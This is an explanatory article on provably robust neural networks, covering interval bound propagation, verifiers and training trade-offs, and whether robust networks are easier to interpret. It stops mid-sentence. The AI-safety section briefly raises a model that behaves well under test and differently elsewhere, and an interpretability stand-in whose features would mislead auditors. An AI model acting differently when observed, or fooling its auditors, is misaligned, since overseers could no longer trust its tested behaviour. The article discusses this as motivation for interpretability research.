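# Provably robust neural networks without heavy regularisation, and whether robust networks are easier to interpret

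## What is being guaranteed, and what "interpretable" could mean

A neural network is provably robust on a particular input if there is a mathematical proof that no small change to that input will alter the network's answer. Researchers began to want such proofs in the 2010s, after they found that image classifiers with excellent test scores fail on altered pictures that look unchanged to a person. An attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one by shifting each pixel slightly in a chosen direction. An input deliberately altered in small ways to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

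The first training methods that made proofs of robustness possible constrained the network so strongly that it lost much of its accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers have since worked largely on constraining it less. In a separate line of research, some claim that robust networks are also easier for people to understand. "Robust" can mean that a proof exists or only that known attacks fail, and "interpretable" has at least five meanings, so a network can be interpretable in one sense but not in another.

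### The perturbation ball

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. A photograph of a ship from this collection has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The network turns the list into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change every one of them by at most some amount ε. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may move two brightness levels up or down; with ε = 8/255, eight levels. These are the two usual radii for CIFAR-10. The set of all images within reach is the perturbation ball, and ε is its radius:

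$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number, so this "ball" is a box with 3,072 dimensions. Other ways of measuring distance give rounder balls. Even at a radius of 2/255, the box holds up to 5 to the power 3,072 distinct pictures, a number with more than two thousand digits, which is far too many to check one at a time.

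Testing random pictures from the ball is a poor substitute for a guarantee. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks tolerate a good deal of random noise, because in most directions the nearest image with a different label is far away. In a few directions it is very close, and attackers look for those.

Robustness can now have an exact definition. Write $f(x')_i$ for the score of class $i$ on image $x'$, and $y$ for the correct class. The lead of the correct class over a rival $i$ is

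$$m_i(x') = f(x')_y - f(x')_i$$

and the network is robust at $x$ if every lead is positive at every $x'$ in the ball. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write this as a single minimisation: find the smallest lead anywhere in the ball, then check that it is above zero.

The guarantee covers only one photograph, one radius and one kind of change. A proof at radius 2/255 does not establish robustness at 8/255, to a ten-degree rotation of the same ship, or on any other photograph.

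### Three accuracies

The guarantee applies to one image at a time, so researchers summarise it as a share of a test set. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark for training methods of this kind, reports three shares. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack program has searched the ball for an adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out adversarial examples anywhere in the ball.

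For a given network, test set and radius, certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack. A proof for an image guarantees that its ball contains no adversarial example, so no attack can find one and the image also counts towards accuracy under attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that do exist, so some images that count towards accuracy under attack may not be robust. The true share of robust images therefore lies between the two figures.

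The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a network that Mao and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 72.41% accuracy under a strong one. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the proving program certified none of the first ten images with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. The network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%, so the failed proofs don't show that it is fragile. The network with the highest certified accuracy at the same radius scored 67.69% under attack and 64.41% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within just over three percentage points.

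### The worst-case training problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the scores are on an image. Training for robustness replaces the loss on the image with the worst loss in the ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

The outer part selects the weights with the smallest average loss over images and labels, and the inner part selects the most damaging image in each ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this formulation to Madry and colleagues in 2018. They also note that computing the inner maximum exactly during training is impractical. Practical methods therefore estimate it, some from below and others from above.

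Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss in the ball from below. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in the ball and computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves back into the ball if the step went outside, and repeats. The network then trains on the final image. Because that image is in the ball, its loss cannot exceed the maximum, but it may be much lower.

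Certified training works from above. For each rival class it computes a lower limit on the correct class's lead, valid over the entire ball, and puts those limits into the loss in place of the real leads. The simplest way to get the limits is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. The result cannot be smaller than the true maximum, though it may be much larger. Melis and colleagues set out the relation as a chain:

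$$L_{\text{adversarial}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L \;\le\; L_{\text{certified}}$$

The standard loss is $L = \log(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i})$. If the certified loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the sum is below 1 throughout the ball, so every lead $m_i$ is positive there, which proves robustness. No value of the adversarial loss can prove this, because it is measured at only one point in the ball. A high enough value can disprove robustness, however. With ten classes, an adversarial loss above log 10, about 2.30, is possible only if some lead is negative, which means the attack has found an adversarial example.

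Training on the lower estimate can reduce the losses that the search finds while the true maximum stays high. Training on the upper estimate penalises the network for outputs that no image in the ball could produce. This causes over-regularisation, which means constraining the network more than robustness requires and so making it less accurate.

### What verifiers do, and why exact answers are expensive

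After training, a verifier tries to prove that the network is robust on each ball. An incomplete verifier computes lower bounds on the leads. If they are all above zero, the network is robust on that ball. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so an incomplete verifier may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust. A complete verifier can settle every case, given enough time.

A verifier can run out of time, so a run can end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The annual competition for these programs awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two approaches. It computes fast limits first, and where they are inconclusive it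 splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, a procedure known as branch and bound. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so the result for a case very close to the boundary can differ in practice.

Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Verifiers split the problem according to which of the two each ReLU does, because fixing this for every ReLU makes the whole network a linear function, and linear problems are easy. But with n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied *Reluplex*, an early complete verifier, to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

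One might hope for a shortcut. Katz and colleagues argued that none exists in general, because the problem is NP-complete: a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof had a gap, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. The idea is to disguise a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Sälzer and Lange build a network with a single hidden layer that computes

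$$\sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

Every input $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. For each clause, $s$ is the sum of three terms, one for each variable, where the term is $x$ if the variable appears plainly and $1 - x$ if it appears with a "not". The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). At such a point, the penalties are all zero only if every clause has at least one true term. So the output reaches n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

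This is a robustness question in all but name. The allowed inputs form a perturbation ball of radius 1/2 around a uniformly grey image. Give the correct class a fixed score of n/2 and let the formula be the score of a rival. Somewhere in the ball the rival draws level if the puzzle is solvable, and nowhere if it is not. (The gap in the original proof was in the part meant to force inputs to 0 or 1, which in fact accepted everything in between.)

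NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a trained image classifier need not be that hard to verify. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign across the whole ball needs no splitting, and Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their aircraft networks because the search could avoid splitting many ReLUs. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the network, so training can affect it.

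### Five meanings of "interpretable"

A network can be proved robust without anyone understanding how it works. The proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every input in a ball, but not why it gives that answer. The claim that robust networks are easier to understand needs its own definitions, and people who make it have meant at least five different things by it.

The most visible sense of "interpretable" concerns pictures. The input gradient measures how sensitive a network's score is to each input pixel, and drawing it as an image gives a saliency map. For many networks the map looks like static. When people judge that it shows structure belonging to the class, such as the outline of a ship, researchers call the gradient perceptually aligned.

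*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network actually computes. In the paper's example, a system has an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a sentence justifying each decision. These sentences will be persuasive because the component learned from persuasive ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made the decision.

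An explanation can also be useful by helping people predict what a network will do. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists building a better internal model for future decisions among the purposes that explanations serve between people. An experiment can test for this by showing people some explanations and then asking them to guess the network's answers on new inputs. A faithful explanation may not help them, since a complete printout of the network's weights is as faithful as a description can be, yet no reader could predict the answers from it.

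The remaining two meanings concern the network's interior. Researchers often treat a layer's activity as a sum of features, each a direction that represents something in the input, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which makes them overlap and interfere. This is called superposition. A network is interpretable in this sense if its features can be separated. Researchers usually try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The resulting features can also mislead. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) imagine a stand-in of this type in which the same reassuring features activate for every input. These features would be stable under every attack but carry no information about the model.

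Finally, a network may be easy to interpret because a small circuit produces the behaviour being studied. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measures circuit size by keeping the k most important connections at their normal values and setting all the others to the values they take on an altered prompt. The score is 0 if the behaviour is no better than on the altered prompt and 1 if it is fully restored. Circuit size is the smallest tested k that reaches a chosen score, and Elimadi requires a score of at least 0.85 to count a circuit as faithful. Separable features do not guarantee a small circuit, since a network could spread one behaviour over many such features,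 with several backups.

### The hypothesis in five versions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that robust networks seemed easier to understand because their internal representations looked closer to human intuition, though they said this was still to be confirmed. The idea is that adversarial examples work through patterns people cannot see, so a network that has stopped responding to those patterns has to rely on the remaining ones, which may be the ones people see too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose more specifically that attacks exploit interference between overlapping features inside the network, so a network that resists attacks should have less overlap.

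The hypothesis is a different claim under each meaning of "interpretable", and could be false in a different way. Every row compares a robust network with a network of the same design after standard training.

| Meaning | What robustness training should produce | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients that look right | Saliency maps in which people recognise the class | People recognise the class no more often |
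| Faithful explanations | Explanations that match the network's computation better | Altering the pixels an explanation ranks highest affects the answer no more than before |
| Help with prediction | Explanations from which people guess new answers more accurately | Their guesses do not improve |
| Separable features | Internal activity with less overlap between features | An SAE of equal size and sparsity reconstructs the activity no better |
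| Small circuits | Fewer connections needed for the same behaviour at the same score | The circuit is as large or larger |

"Robustness training" can also mean either adversarial or certified training. These affect the weights differently, so a finding about networks that merely withstand attacks does not automatically apply to networks with proven robustness. This distinction brings the number of separate claims to ten, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

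### Why AI safety researchers care

AI safety researchers want to know how a system will behave in untested situations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They argue that behavioural tests alone are not enough, because a model could behave well under test and differently elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is one response, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists greater assurance about how AI systems behave among the field's aims. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current interpretability methods are good enough for the failures that matter most. A known training method that made networks easier to analyse would help where those methods struggle.

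The same people also care about robustness for its own sake. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, calls it a testbed, because a field that cannot defend a classifier against tiny changes to pixels is unlikely to solve harder safety problems. He also holds that robust networks tend to be more interpretable and interpretable networks more robust. Explanations can be attacked too. An auditor who reads a model's features to decide whether a request is dangerous needs those features to stay accurate when someone rewords the request. Ladner and Althoff therefore use verifiers to compute a limit on how far an explanation can depart from the model over a whole set of altered inputs.

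## Interval bounds and the constraint they put on weights

Certified training computes lower limits on the leads for every image it trains on, so the calculation has to be fast. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods of 2026 still rely on it. On an ordinary network, its limits are usually too loose to prove much. Training on these limits changes the weights in a way that tightens the limits but reduces natural accuracy.

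### From a box of pixels to a loss

IBP describes the possible values in a layer by a box, which has a centre μ and a radius r for each neuron. At the input, the centre is the image and every radius is ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, give the rules that carry this box through the network. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, and it changes the box to

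$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The centre passes through like any other input. The radius needs absolute values because a negative weight widens the output range just as much as a positive one. If a neuron computes 3a − 2b, and a and b can each move by 0.1, its value can move by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

The ReLU is simpler to bound. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP only needs to apply it to the two ends of each range. A range from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, and a range entirely below zero becomes the single value 0.

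At the last layer, every class has a lower and an upper limit on its score. Gowal and colleagues build a worst case by giving the correct class its lower limit and every rival its upper limit. Subtracting a rival's score from the correct class's score in this worst case gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead over that rival, and these lower limits go into the certified loss.

Interval bounds become somewhat tighter if a rival class's score is subtracted from the correct class's score before the last layer is bounded. Suppose a neuron h lies between 1 and 2, the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h. The correct class's lead is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1. Bounding the scores separately gives [3, 6] and [2, 4], which only guarantees a lead of at least 3 − 4 = −1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last affine layer with the subtraction and bound the lead directly.

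Training on the certified loss at full strength from the first step is unstable. Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the certified loss equals the natural one, and raise ε slowly to its target. They found this gradual increase necessary. They also found that a final training radius above the test radius can give robustness that carries over better to new images. A second schedule mixes the two losses:

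$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{natural}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{certified}}$$

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls slowly, so the network learns to classify before it has to do so provably, which helped natural accuracy. A final value of 1/2 worked well on all four image datasets tested. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original method raised ε over hundreds of passes through the training data, and later work shortened this schedule with better starting weights and an added penalty.

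### A network that IBP misjudges

A network with two inputs and no ReLUs is enough to show where the looseness comes from. Its first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its second layer is (1, 1):

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad f = h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$$

Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so the output lies in [−2, 2]. IBP puts $h_1$ and $h_2$ each in [−2, 2], which is correct, and then adds the ranges to get [−4, 4]. An output of 4 would need both neurons to equal 2, but $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. The box stores a range for each neuron but not their shared dependence on $x_2$, so IBP can't cancel the $x_2$ terms.

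If both rows of the first layer are (1, 1), the output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Its true range is [−4, 4], and IBP gives the same range because no terms cancel.

Now suppose that the lead of the correct class is $2x_1 + 3$. It never falls below 1, so the network is robust, but with the original weights IBP gives a lower limit of −1 and can't prove robustness. A network whose first-layer rows are both (1, 0) computes the same function, and IBP gives it the correct limit of 1. Whether IBP succeeds therefore depends on the weights themselves, not only on the function they compute.

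Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, turn this into a measurement. For a two-layer linear network, the true radius of the output and the radius from IBP are

$$r_{\text{true}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

where ε stands for the list of input radii. The true radius takes absolute values after multiplying the layers, when opposite terms have already cancelled, and IBP takes them before. Propagation tightness, written τ, is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 2/4 = 0.5 for the first network above and 1 for the one with equal rows. At τ = 1 IBP is exact, and near 0 its limits are almost useless.

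ReLUs complicate the measurement because different inputs switch different neurons off. Mao and colleagues take one image, drop the neurons that are off and treat the rest as a linear network. This is exact when the ball of inputs around the image is small enough. On a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared this method with an exact calculation. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

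### What exact bounds demand of the signs

In a two-layer linear network, an input affects an output along several paths, one through each hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact only if no two paths between the same input and output contribute with opposite signs. This follows from the formulas, because the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of absolute values only when no terms have opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights always meet this condition, but they perform poorly. Some networks with negative weights also meet it.

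The condition is strict. Any two inputs and two outputs have four overall effects between them, one for each input-output pair. A single hidden neuron connects them through four paths. Each of the four weights involved appears in two paths, so the product of the paths' contributions is a perfect square, which is positive if no weight is zero. When IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the overall effect it contributes to, so the product of the four overall effects is also positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth. Such a network could not have one output that rises with both inputs and another that rises with the first and falls with the second.

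With d inputs and d outputs, there are d² overall effects, one for each input-output pair. Mao and colleagues show that only 2d − 1 of their signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. Setting weights to zero avoids this constraint but removes connections.

Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. For a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, the ratio of the average true radius to the average IBP radius is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$. The true effect of an input is a sum of d terms with random signs, which grows like √d, while IBP sums their absolute values, and that sum grows like d. With 500 hidden neurons, the ratio is 0.056. Each further pair of layers multiplies the ratio's upper bound by a similar factor, so six linear layers of that width start with a ratio below 0.0002.

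Recurrent networks show the same problem in an extreme form because they apply a layer repeatedly to a running state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two state variables in which each step rotates the state, shrinks it to 85% of its length, and adds a new input of size at most ε. The state never gets longer than 5ε. But IBP drops the minus signs from the rotation, which turns the shrinking into growth by a factor of 1.2 per step, and after 50 steps the IBP radius exceeds 22,000ε. In models such as Mamba, which multiply each state variable by a non-negative factor, all the looseness comes from within the steps and none from repeating them. For the rotating state, using discs instead of boxes keeps the error bounded.

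### What IBP training does to a network

Training on IBP bounds raises tightness. Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks, under some technical assumptions, that the part of the loss due to the box never pushes tightness down. They also measure tightness in ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, they compare five training methods on the same four-layer architecture and certify with a complete verifier, though the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from those methods' own papers. COLT uses no IBP bounds, IBP-R adds them as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates a box smaller than the full perturbation ball.

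| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Tightness at 8/255 | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

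At both radii, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises, but the pattern for certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP has by far the highest tightness and the lowest certified accuracy of the four certified methods, so a strong verifier can prove robustness for networks on which IBP's own bounds are very loose. At 8/255, the two methods with the highest tightness also have the highest certified accuracy. In a separate experiment on a smaller network, high tightness similarly lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it from 0.01 upwards.

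If the sign condition is what reduces accuracy, a larger network should lose less, because it has more ways to meet the condition and still fit the data. This held when Mao and colleagues widened a fully connected MNIST network from 100 to 400 neurons per layer. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 67.7% to 79.9%, while tightness fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.80. Widening helped convolutional networks much less. Doubling the width of the standard seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

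As depth increased from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should be able to fit more. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that the deepest networks used their extra capacity to keep the bounds usable.

Narrow layers can loosen interval bounds even when they lose no information. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so in principle a layer with k neurons can carry all the information in data with k degrees of freedom. Mao and colleagues analyse a random linear version of this compression. They show that with k = 100 and a very large number of inputs, compressing and reconstructing leaves each point unchanged, but the smallest possible box grows about 8-fold and the IBP box about 64-fold.

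### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that restricts which networks training can produce. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. A common one is the ℓ1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, multiplied by a strength that the researcher chooses. Kaulen and colleagues tune an ℓ1 penalty in certified training, along with a second penalty designed to stabilise IBP. Setting either strength to zero removes that penalty.

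IBP also regularises implicitly, through the way it computes the loss. The simplest case is a single affine layer in which the lead of the correct class is w·x + b. Its lower limit over the ball is

$$w \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ1 penalty has appeared inside the loss with strength ε, although nobody added it. For one layer this limit is exact, so the penalty is the true price of robustness. In deeper networks the product |W₂||W₁| takes its place, which adds up the absolute contributions of all paths, including those that cancel in reality. That excess is the over-regularisation. No separate strength setting controls it, so a researcher can weaken it only by shrinking the box, giving the certified loss less weight or computing the limits in another way.

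Making the weights smaller does not remove the excess. Halving every output of the example network also halves the true range, the IBP range and the leads, so tightness stays at 0.5. To raise tightness, training has to change the pattern of the weights, not just their size.

An explicit penalty could be called aggressive if its strength is large, but the constraint from IBP is harder to judge. High tightness alone is not enough evidence, since a large radius may require it. A more useful test is to compare the network with a less constrained one of the same design, at the same radius and with an equally strong verifier. If the less constrained network has higher natural accuracy and at least equal certified accuracy, the extra constraint had no benefit.

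By that test IBP is aggressive at 2/255. SABR beats it by 12.6 points of natural accuracy and 6.4 points of certified accuracy on the same design, with less than a quarter of the tightness. The case is weaker at 8/255, where SABR again does better on both counts but by only 0.2 points in certified accuracy, and is almost as constrained, with a tightness of 0.950. IBP-R, with a tightness of 0.124, gains natural accuracy but loses about three points of certified accuracy.

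### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

If loose bounds cause the excess, training on tighter ones should reduce it. IBP is the loosest of the convex relaxations, methods that replace each layer with a simpler description that includes every output the layer can produce. CROWN, a tighter relaxation published independently as DeepPoly, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. It traces these bounds back to the input, which lets opposite terms cancel, and it gives the exact range [−2, 2] on the two-input example.

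In training, though, the tighter relaxations often do worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five relaxations. They scored the tightness of each relaxation by how many images it could certify, over a range of radii, on one ordinarily trained network. (This score is not the same as propagation tightness.)

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
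|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

The result is odd because a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one does, on any network. The best network for the tighter relaxation must therefore be at least as good as the best for the looser one. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent, which improves the weights in small downhill steps, fails to find the good networks. They attribute this to two properties of the loss, shown in the middle columns of the table.

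One is continuity. Take a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a single weight w. For w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line. It uses the constant 0 if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the line x + w otherwise. The resulting lower bound is 1 for w ≤ 0, but drops to w just above zero. At w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01, and following its slope would increase w, although a tiny decrease to w = 0 would raise the bound to 1. A large network has many such jumps, and the slope on one side carries no information about the bound on the other.

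Sensitivity, the other property, describes how complicated the limits become as functions of the weights. When the first-layer weights move along a line, IBP's limits are piecewise linear. The limits from CROWN and DeepZ are ratios of polynomials, because the slopes of their bounding lines depend on limits from earlier layers. The degree of these polynomials can reach $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$, where M is the layer width and B is half the number of layers, rounded down, minus one. For five layers of 100 neurons, counting each ReLU layer separately, the degree can reach 60,000. This is a worst case, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

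The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation because the relaxations also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues tested it more directly by modifying IBP. They widened its ranges by an amount that jumped as the weights changed, and varied the number of jumps while keeping the looseness comparable. At a looseness setting of 2, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 78.3% with the fewest jumps to 68.0% with a hundred times as many, and to 11.3%, about as good as guessing, with a thousand times as many. At a very small looseness setting, the number of jumps had little effect. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

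In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) smooth the loss instead. They replace its value at each set of weights with an average over many nearby sets, drawn with Gaussian noise, which makes abrupt changes gradual and flattens shallow local minima. On a small network trained this way, DeepPoly certified more images than IBP at every radius tested, as the explanation predicts. At the larger radii, however, IBP with ordinary gradients still did best, with 25.7% against 22.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

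A version that needs less computation averages the gradients from two noisy copies of the weights. On a five-layer network at 2/255, it certified 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images, against 56.4% for MTL-IBP, a strong method that mixes IBP with adversarial training. The same experiments also show exceptions to the paradox. On a narrower five-layer network at this radius, DeepPoly without smoothing certified 53.2%, compared with 45.4% for plain IBP. DeepPoly still takes too much computation for the seven-layer networks that give the best results. Balauca and colleagues do not know whether continuity and sensitivity fully explain the paradox.

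### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that accurate networks with good IBP bounds exist, so the accuracy loss is avoidable in principle. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network has IBP limits within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. An accurate classifier can therefore be closely approximated by a network that IBP certifies almost as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps, clipping its output so that the error in a slice cannot exceed the slice's height. They give no method for finding such a network by training, and they leave open how large it has to be.

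That tolerance matters, as Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) show in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They take three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative, and require robustness at every radius below 1, the radius at which the balls around the points touch. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but IBP cannot prove it for a ReLU network of any size. The output has to cross zero at exactly −1 and 1. The paper proves that whenever two inputs on a line give the same output, IBP's range for some box strictly between them includes that output. So some box inside (−1, 1) has a range that includes zero, and IBP cannot prove that the output is positive there.

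Their claim that this explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy seems too strong. At a fixed radius of 0.99, the balls no longer touch, and by the 2019 theorem there is a network that IBP can certify on all three points. Benchmarks also fix the radius in advance. The result for networks with a single hidden layer is harder to dismiss because it also holds at smaller radii. If nine or more points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, IBP cannot prove any such network robust on all of them at radius 0.5. Certification with IBP therefore requires a deeper network for a task that one hidden layer can otherwise handle.

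Tighter relaxations have the same kind of limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions can be written as a ReLU network that a given relaxation analyses exactly. Relaxations tighter than IBP can handle more functions of one variable. For functions of several variables, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately fails on some convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions.

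These theorems don't address whether training finds a certifiable network when one exists. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that it does in one setting, where training updates only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, in infinitely small steps. If the layer is wide enough and ε is small enough, IBP training very probably ends with every training example certified. Above a certain ε, the proof gives no guarantee at any width, a limit that the matching theory of ordinary training does not have. The permitted ε shrinks with the cube of the number of training examples and the 2.5th power of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 inputs, the permitted ε is many orders of magnitude below 2/255, so the theorem does not explain why IBP training works at the radii used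 in practice.

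## Training methods that constrain the network less

Most methods that improved on plain IBP train on a loss that can fall below the worst loss in the perturbation ball, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from a verifier, which checks the trained network on each test image.

Constraining the network less during training does not make a proof of robustness less rigorous, because the proof depends only on the final weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, call a training method sound if its loss is always an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and unsound otherwise. Unsound losses are designed to approximate the worst-case loss more closely than interval losses do, and may be above or below it. The resulting networks tend to be more accurate but harder to certify, and they became practical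 only as verifiers improved.

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) shows how much the share of images certified depends on the verifier. Its experiment trained CIFAR-10 networks under progressively weaker interval constraints and certified each one with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BAB, a complete verifier. After full IBP training, all three certified about the same share of images. As the constraint weakened, the share that IBP could certify dropped quickly, although training still used IBP to compute the loss. MN-BAB certified more images at first, because the networks classified more of them correctly, and certified fewer only when the constraint became too weak for it as well.

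### Tighter bounds that remain valid

CROWN-IBP is an exception, because its bounds stay valid during training. Full CROWN traces linear bounds back to the input for every neuron in every layer, so its cost grows with the square of the depth. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) does the tracing only once, for the leads at the output. A forward pass with IBP gives each ReLU an input range. The method then replaces every ReLU that could go either way with a pair of straight lines fitted to that range. A backward pass starts from each lead and substitutes these lines layer by layer, until the lower limit is a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute. The loss uses a mixture of this limit and the one from plain IBP:

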